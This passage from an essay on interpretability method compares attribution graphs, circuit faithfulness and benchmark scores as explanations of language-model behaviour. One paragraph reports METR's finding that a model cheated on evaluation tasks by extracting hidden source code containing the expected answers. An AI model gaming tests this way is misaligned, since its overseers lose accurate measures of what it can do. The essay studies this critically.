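and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt and one output token. It shows the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens, with arrows for the effects between them. The error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace where their influence came from.

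A complete graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the parts with the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they group similar features by hand. In one example, the network completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group the three together.

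The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that network and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How well the substitute works

Without the error terms, the best replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude words that are too easy to predict. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

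Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. This is their own judgement, and they say it is difficult to quantify. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the network does.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on the unexplained error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than an error term, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths with no error terms. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were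 0.78 and 0.37.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts their results. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a design that lets the number of active features vary between layers. This design had the highest completeness and replacement scores of the four compared on the same 100 prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of the grouping.

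*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The prompts came from a narrow set of tasks, so this figure isn't comparable with the earlier 50%.

Attention is harder to deal with. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads connect fewer positions. After this training, 90% of the influence came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary GPT-2, on average over ten graphs. The graphs are much easier to follow, but they describe a network whose weights the researchers have changed.

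A good imitation of each layer also doesn't guarantee a good imitation of the whole network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with substitutes built from the network's own neurons. The transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs about as well as some of these substitutes, but they changed the network's final predictions more than any neuron-based substitute did.

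### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answered all of the researchers' simple addition prompts correctly, so from its outputs it looks like a network that can add. To see how it adds, the researchers made an attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=". They also recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which fully describes the feature's behaviour on such sums.

The graph shows several pathways working in parallel. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. In another, features that respond to the approximate size of the numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, these pathways give 95.

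When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, so the explanation isn't exact. Both experiments changed the final-digit pathway but left the pathway for approximate size mostly intact.

The lookup feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. For example, Haiku has to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature is active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the feature to add, and that the feature's label doesn't just fit one prompt.

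Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the same sum in a conversation, then asked how it got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer to the sum contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

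The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does combine 6 and 9. But the graph shows an approximate sum where the school method has a carried 1. A carry could be hidden in the frozen attention or the error terms, so its absence from the graph is only weak evidence against it. The experiments are stronger evidence, because if the tens digit depended on a carry, disturbing the final digits should also have disturbed the part of the computation that fixes the tens, and it didn't.

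The answer "95", Haiku's self-report and the graph describe different things. The answer is about numbers, but as evidence about Haiku it shows what the network outputs for a given input. The self-report is worded as a description of the process that produced the answer, but it is a second output with its own causes, and it most directly shows how Haiku explains addition. To explain the self-report, a researcher would need another graph, traced back from the words about carrying. The graph for "95" directly describes the local replacement model for one prompt, and it describes Haiku only as far as experiments on Haiku support it.

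The record of correct answers and the graph are therefore compatible models of one network. As a model of the process, the self-report is wrong about the step it was supposed to explain.

### Whether a false model can explain

Critics of explainable AI have argued that substitute models can only rationalise what a network did. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. One of his examples is LIME, which fits a simple linear equation to a network's behaviour around a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan, and uses the equation to estimate which facts about the applicant mattered most. Critics point out that the equation works quite differently from the network and sometimes predicts a different decision.

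Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still help people understand them. In his view, a substitute such as LIME's equation, which is a model of a model, can provide understanding without matching the original perfectly or computing its answers in a similar way.

This is a good defence of LIME, which is only meant to identify the inputs that mattered. It is a weaker defence of an attribution graph. The claim that Haiku combines an approximate sum with a final digit is about the steps of the computation, and it is false if the substitute model used different steps from Haiku. An idealised model can be wrong about many things and still be explanatory, as long as it is right about what it is supposed to explain.

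Emily Sullivan wants a way to tell good idealisations from bad ones. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Because of this simplification, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the Dutch health institute later removed the 5 km limit. Both models contain falsehoods, but those in the Dutch model affected the answer people wanted from it.

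Her framework asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation would serve that purpose, which test would show that the idealisation has succeeded, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. As possible tests for minimalist idealisation, Emily Sullivan considers three rules:

- Under the "map" rule, the substitute $e$ must give the same output as the original $b$ for every input: $b(x) = e(x)$ for all $x$.
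- Under the "elimination" rule, removing the inputs that the substitute marks as irrelevant must leave the original's decision unchanged.
- Under the "prob" rule, it is enough for either of these to hold with a probability above some threshold.

She finds that LIME and similar methods often fail. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the original network only about 85% of the time. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, she sees that matching outputs is not enough.

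Haiku's self-report describes the school method of addition, which gives the right answer to every sum. Haiku also answered every sum correctly on the researchers' prompts, so the school method matches its answers there and passes the "map" rule perfectly. But the method seems to be wrong about how Haiku adds. The replacement model for the 18-layer network fails the same rule on half its test prompts, yet graphs based on such a model may still be closer to the truth about the steps a network takes.

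"Elimination", applied to features instead of inputs, is a better test for a graph. However, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the parts they highlight are enough to produce the answer. Their diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that detect that the prompt is about mathematics. This is reasonable if the question is why Haiku outputs 95 rather than 98, but the diagrams don't explain why it outputs a number at all.

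Andrés Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses very simple substitutes for complicated networks, such as short lists of rules that summarise how a network makes decisions. Although these surrogates resemble the toy models that scientists use, Páez points out that they represent another model rather than something in the world. Fleisher's comparison can obscure this difference. Páez thinks existing theories of understanding don't easily cover such surrogates.

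Physicists can't inspect a gas molecule by molecule, but researchers can record every activation in a network and run the original and the substitute side by side. This difference partly helps the idealisation view, because researchers have less excuse for leaving a distortion unchecked. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Experiments on the mouse first explain the mouse, and researchers still have to show that the results carry over to the patient.

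### When models of one network contradict each other

Margaret Morrison raised a harder problem for perspectivism in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011). Physicists have used more than thirty models of the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats it as a drop of fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and helps explain fission. The shell model treats the particles as moving almost independently in quantum orbits, and explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. These models make contradictory assumptions about the nucleus. Morrison argues that calling the nucleus a drop from one perspective and a set of orbits from another doesn't help, since this leaves open what the nucleus is actually like.

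Many models of neural networks omit different things without contradicting each other. An attribution graph with frozen attention could not explain why GPT-2 Small's Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". It would show only that "Mary" was the answer because "Mary" appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains this attention but leaves out the MLPs, which the graph's transcoders describe.

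Other idealised models describe the same thing in different terms. Around the time of the Haiku study, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several other language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock, and add by combining the positions. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show essentially the same method, with some features tracking approximate size and others the final digit. The two descriptions don't match perfectly, because features for numbers that start with particular digits can't be described naturally in terms of circles. But choosing between the descriptions is mostly a matter of convenience.

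Real contradictions also occur. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer network should continue with "Denmark". A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a long chain in which features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, which helps activate more features for Copenhagen. In the cross-layer graph, the Copenhagen features collapse into the first layer and the loop disappears. The two graphs can't both be right about whether the original network has this loop, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

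Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues, who deny that a network has one true decomposition, can reply that the two graphs serve different purposes. The short graph shows more clearly which concept led to "Denmark" because it leaves out repetition. The long graph better shows what happens at each layer. This reply is sensible as long as nobody uses the short graph to describe what happens at each layer. If two models imply conflicting answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, even if the network has no single true decomposition.

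### Whether the features belong to the network

A more basic worry is that a graph might reflect the transcoder's dictionary more than the network. The dictionary is the collection of sparse features that the transcoder learns, and a different one would divide the same activations differently.

Some results support the worry. In twelve different prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. The number of ways Haiku can arrive at "during" therefore seems to depend partly on the size of the transcoder.

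*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, for ordinary transcoders, the part of a connection between two features that stays the same for every input is a property of the substitute. It is true of the original network only to the extent that the substitute approximates that network, and the usual calculation does not show how large the resulting error might be. The paper also notes that one kind of sparse autoencoder, trained only to preserve the network's final outputs, is unstable when training starts from different random numbers.

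*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by contrast, argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, the network already had neurons for those features, so they are not artefacts of the dictionary.

The pluralist can accept that people choose the dictionary. People also chose where to draw lines of latitude, and a ship can still be at 40 degrees north. For the pluralist, what matters is that the network determines whether statements made with the dictionary are true. Suppressing a feature changes activations in the original network, and that same network produces the output. The researchers could not have produced Haiku's answer of 98 by relabelling features.

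This suggests that a distortion is harmless if undoing it would not change the answer to the question being asked. Physicists can add the missing interactions back into the ideal gas law one term at a time and see that they hardly matter at low pressure. Interpretability researchers can let the attention patterns vary again, or use a different dictionary, and see whether the pathways for the final digit and approximate size are still there. The subject has changed if a claim is true of the idealised model but false of the original, for example if suppressing a feature has the predicted effect only in the replacement model.

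The evidence so far is mixed. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and those their graphs predicted. They also disturbed the original network and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 where 1 is identical, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their way of intervening almost guarantees some agreement, because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from fixed weights. Claims about single steps and about outputs that change as predicted therefore have better support than claims about long chains of features.

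Training could reduce the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal called Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder if small changes in the input affect its output differently from the original MLP's. The transcoder would have to match both the MLP's outputs and how they change with the input, which should make it more reliable on unfamiliar text.

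The same test applies to scores. For the imaginary network that never carries, a tester can undo the averaging by scoring sums with and without a carry separately. If both scores were close to 55%, the average would be a harmless simplification. Since they are 0% and 100%, the average still predicts results on similar sets of sums, but it misdescribes the network if read as its chance of getting a particular sum right.

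## Which system and which behaviour each method covers

If a network adds numbers but never carries, its average score doesn't show which sums it gets wrong. Circuit researchers usually report faithfulness as an average too. Both averages depend on more than the network's weights, and the other factors differ between the two methods, though people describe both averages as facts about "the model".

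### Two averages

With everything it depends on written out, a behavioural score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\,\theta,\tau,h)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a task from the tester's collection $D$, and $y$ is the answer or series of actions the network produces. $\theta$ is the weights, $\tau$ is the sampling settings, $h$ is the harness and $s$ is the scoring rule. The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over tasks and over the outputs the network might produce for each task.

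Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, write faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}$$

On a single prompt, the margin $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other answer. The bars stand for averages over prompts. $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with the components outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit, used as the baseline. If $F$ is 1, the circuit has the same average margin as the full network. $F$ can exceed 1 if the circuit's average margin is larger than the network's.

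| | Behavioural score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Weights, tasks, sampling settings, harness, scoring rule | Weights, prompts, margin, ablation method |
| State of the network | Intact | Intact in one run, partly overwritten in the others |
| Output covered | A whole answer or a long series of actions | Usually one token from a short list |
| Left out | The computation inside, and which tasks fail | Everything after that token, and which prompts the circuit gets wrong |

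The two methods overlap in $\bar m_M$. It is a behavioural score, with the margin as its scoring rule and no sampling or harness.

### One set of weights, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

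With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long. Astra's reasoning setting also differed between the two headline scores, with "max" used for the first and "high" for the second, but the gap is just as striking when the settings match.

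| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning made a large but inconsistent difference with the Standard harness, where "low" did worse than "none", and almost no difference with the other harness. A tester's estimate of how much Astra gains from reasoning would therefore depend on the harness.

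OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment from July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

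ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It doesn't treat either as the correct one. It's easy to mistakenly compare scores across the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

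Neither harness alters the weights. Each harness determines the network's input at each step, so the network computes the same function on different inputs under the two harnesses. A circuit for a single step would take those inputs as given. It might show how Astra uses a note to choose its next move, but not how the note got there or what the harness had discarded. The benchmark score measures the combined performance of the network and the harness over a whole game.

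The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

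All three figures come from the same runs, with the same weights and harness. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. To explain Sol's time horizon by tracing its computations, a researcher would first have to choose one of the figures, because writing a program and finding a hidden answer probably involve different steps.

Time horizons also depend on how researchers convert human working time into a measure of difficulty. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both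 are tenfold increases.

Some conclusions are more robust than the scores behind them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR still describe AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

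### One circuit, several degrees of faithfulness

Circuit researchers have a similar problem. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that a circuit's faithfulness depends greatly on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues have since measured the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 Small circuit in three ways. When they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, $F$ was 0.956. When they used activations from a single sentence with three different names, which is called resampling, it was 0.644. With constants trained to bring the circuit's outputs as close as possible to the network's, it was 0.906. (The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is a plain ratio of logit differences, with no baseline subtracted.)

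The low figure for resampling is unsurprising, because activations from a single sentence can carry a lot of information about names unrelated to the question, whereas an average over many sentences carries little about any one name.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Wang and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, took their replacement sentences from the same template as the original, and the circuit scores higher with these than it would with unrelated text. The metric matters too, because a circuit can preserve the margin between two names while changing the probabilities of other words.

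The usual restriction to one token also limits which behaviours researchers can study. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test circuits for subtraction in three language models but could use only Llama 3.1, because the other two split numbers into digits, so an answer such as 47 takes two tokens. An ordinary behavioural evaluation can test subtraction in all three. ARC-AGI-3 is even harder to study under this restriction, since a single game can run to hundreds of frames.

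### A perfect average that misses an error

Faithfulness can be perfect even when a circuit and a network give different answers. Suppose researchers test both on two prompts and get these margins:

| | Full network | Circuit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| Second prompt | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{2-0}{2-0} = 1$$

The negative margin means that the network gets the second prompt wrong, while the circuit gets it right. The circuit therefore can't explain the network's mistake.

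Zhang and colleagues tested real circuits by splitting prompts into those the network answers correctly and those it gets wrong, then counting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network in each group. A circuit reproduces an error only if it gives the same wrong answer.

GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit.

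| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same answer when the network is right | Same answer when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduce the network's correct answers but miss most of its errors, even though the automated methods' objective was to match the network's full output distribution, including those errors.

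An accuracy score would not show that the circuit and the network make mostly different mistakes. If the percentages for Wang and colleagues' circuit held across all 100,000 sentences, the circuit would be about 99.4% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the network. But the circuit would make roughly 600 mistakes, and only about 134 of them would be on the 884 sentences the network gets wrong.

Errors are so rare in this task that they have little effect on which circuit a search finds. But rarity can't be the whole explanation for why circuits reproduce errors poorly. Zhang and colleagues also used multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark called ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, wrongly answered 38.4% of the harder questions used to find its circuit. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's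 right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Circuits reproduce a network's errors less often than its correct answers partly because errors often have small margins, so a slight disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, the gap often narrowed. It disappeared for Llama on the harder science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of errors but only 46.7% of these correct answers, so that circuit reproduces small-margin answers poorly whether they are right or wrong. But gaps remained for every circuit in the GPT-2 Small task, and for Gemma 2 on the easier science questions at several circuit sizes.

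One exception was a task in which a small network has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of this network's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. But a small gap between these two rates doesn't always mean that a circuit matches the network well. For a hand-built circuit on the same task, resampling cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

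When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in an ACDC search on GPT-2 Small, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 sentences, that would mean matching about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

### Finding what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues reproduced many more of the network's errors by adding to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They searched for attention heads that, when restored at particular positions in the sentence, would bring back the errors without disrupting the correct answers. They chose 63 such additions from 3,574 candidates and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the network got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the network rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on those errors and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers.

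Random additions of the same kind never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors. When the researchers instead raised the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, by a fixed amount, the original circuit reproduced 20.4% of the errors with the same loss of correct answers. The restored heads therefore carry information about which sentences the network gets wrong.

Some of that information concerns the object being given, which should be irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit had newly reproduced. They replaced what the restored heads read from the object, such as a bone, with what those heads would have read from "snack". The circuit then produced the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences. Much of the effect passes through the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers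 held the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The researchers don't know what about the object matters.

A second influence comes from five heads in the first layer. They change how the network represents the correct name, which makes the Name Movers less likely to retrieve it. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

So the heads that produce the right answers also help produce the wrong ones when they receive information that the original circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues had found parts that matter to both, but their circuit explains only the right answers. The enlarged circuit still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors, and Zhang and colleagues traced errors this way for only one circuit. They regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

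### What the four views can say

With fixed weights and no sampling, GPT-2 Small makes the same mistake each time it receives the same sentence, so its errors are not just noise in the measurement. They are a second regularity alongside its correct answers, and the accuracy score combines the two. Someone who thinks circuits explain behaviour could reasonably reply that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how the network picks the right name, and that errors fall outside that phenomenon. An explanation of how a heart pumps blood doesn't have to account for every irregular beat. This view can still hold if researchers say whether a circuit is meant to explain the correct answers or the mistakes.

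An ARC-AGI-3 score measures the behaviour of a system that includes the harness, so the mechanism behind that behaviour must include the stored notes and the rules for discarding old messages. The philosophers' definitions allow a mechanism to have parts outside the network, but a circuit inside the network could then explain only some of the steps in a longer process.

If both methods measure a hidden property, it is hard to decide which harness measures it. If the property is the ability to learn a new game, discarding Sol's reasoning might hide an ability it has, just as a noisy room might lower someone's exam result. But ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. On that definition, keeping useful notes is part of the ability, and neither score determines which definition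 to use.

Operationists don't have this difficulty, because for them each harness and each ablation method defines its own concept. They would have more trouble accounting for how researchers then explained the differing results. OpenAI traced Sol's low score to two settings, and Zhang and colleagues traced missing errors to heads that a circuit had omitted. Both groups treated the differing results as results about one network under different conditions.

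The idealisation view best accounts for the missing errors. The 63 additions matter little for explaining why GPT-2 Small usually picks the right name, but a lot for explaining why it fails on a particular sentence. Restoring them barely changes the circuit's agreement with the network on correct answers. Researchers still need to say beforehand which prompts and which answers, right or wrong, the circuit is supposed to cover.

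### Whether matching the tests would help

A tester and a circuit researcher could use the same sentences and measure the same margin between two names, with no harness or sampling. The tester's score would then equal the $\bar m_M$ in the faithfulness formula, and both would clearly be studying the same system and the same choice.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison already meets these conditions, and the circuits still missed most of the errors. Matching the system and the scoring removes those two sources of difference, so any difference that remains is a shortcoming of the circuit, which researchers can investigate and partly repair.

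Matching a circuit analysis to a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 is much harder. Researchers with access to the weights could start with a single move, saving the exact input that each harness supplies at that point in a game and checking whether the network chooses different moves. If it does, they could patch activations between the two runs to find which retained information makes the difference. If the move took several tokens, they would have to analyse each token in turn. To explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, they would also have to trace how each move changes the input to the next over whole games.

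## Whether one behaviour has one mechanism

Even if researchers extended the GPT-2 Small circuit until it matched the network's answer to every sentence, including its wrong answers, they couldn't conclude that the network works the way the circuit does, because different computations can produce the same answers. Another network with the same answers might work differently, and a second search of GPT-2 Small might find a different circuit that fits equally well.

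### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour on any subject. The number of different conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team listing every conversation in which everything one side says makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It narrows down the list after each reply and continues in this way until the hour is over.

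The machine responds sensibly to anything anyone types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that the ability to behave intelligently in every possible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its behaviour. His argument excludes one kind of processing but allows many others. If people lived and traded with Martians for years and then discovered that Martians reason by steps quite different from ours, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

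Nobody could make the list. Even if the questioner made only ten remarks and chose each from the same 1,000, the programmers might need 10<sup>30</sup> different final replies. No real network could store that many, so a tester who asks a wide enough range of questions can be confident that the network isn't just looking up whole conversations. But this inference relies on a fact about the inside of the network, how much it can store, as well as on the test results.

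Block's machine is a problem for operationists. Anyone who defines intelligence as passing a conversation test must call the machine intelligent, because by that definition the test can't be wrong. The case fits the hidden-property view much better, because on that view a test can be a fallible measurement, which we can correct by inspecting the machine. People who think circuits explain behaviour can also accept the case, because they don't need each behaviour to have only one possible mechanism.

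### Two ways to add on a clock

Real networks can begin by memorising answers and later learn to work them out. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and failed on all others. Much later, they quite suddenly began to get the others right, a change researchers call grokking.

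The change inside the networks was gradual. A general method for adding formed in the weights before the scores on new sums jumped, and training later removed the memorised answers. The same network therefore got the training sums right by two different mechanisms, first memorisation and then the general method. A tester could have told the two mechanisms apart with new sums, but would not have seen the second one forming.

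The general method treats numbers as positions on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out how a transformer does this with the cosines and sines of the angles. If $\alpha$ is 270° and $\beta$ is 150°, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=0\times(-0.87)-(-1)\times 0.5=0.5$$

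$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=(-1)\times(-0.87)+0\times 0.5=0.87$$

which are the cosine and sine of 60°. Each possible answer, at angle $\gamma$, then gets a score of $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for the number opposite. The network does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies, which correspond to the different spacings.

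Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found another method in similar networks whose attention could not vary with the input. They called the new method the Pizza and the one described above the Clock. A Pizza network averages the two positions instead of multiplying. Written as a cosine and a sine, 9 is (0, −1) and 5 is (−0.87, 0.5), so the point halfway between them is (−0.43, −0.25). The direction from the centre of the clock to that point is 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60° and again means 2.

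The halfway point is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and this weakens the score:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

On a single circle, three sums that all equal 2 would give the right answer these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
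| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last sum, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A Pizza network works around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

Accurate Clock and Pizza networks behave alike only if the tester describes their behaviour coarsely, such as by marking each answer right or wrong. A test that records how strongly a network prefers the right answer can distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used the effect of the distance between the two input numbers on this preference as one way to classify their networks.

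The discovery of the Pizza algorithm made it risky to assume that a new network adds in a way researchers have already seen. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions the other kind of algorithm but assumes that its own networks use the trigonometric one because they have attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a direct check of a very different network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. That network also used trigonometric identities.

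People who think circuits explain behaviour see modular addition as one phenomenon with two mechanisms. This doesn't contradict their view unless they assume that a circuit found in one network explains another network's answers.

### A dispute about one kind of network

Researchers have also given different explanations of the same kind of network. Mathematicians use the word "group" for a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Clock addition is one example, and the 120 ways to rearrange five playing cards are another. Given any two of these rearrangements, a network that has learned the group can output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

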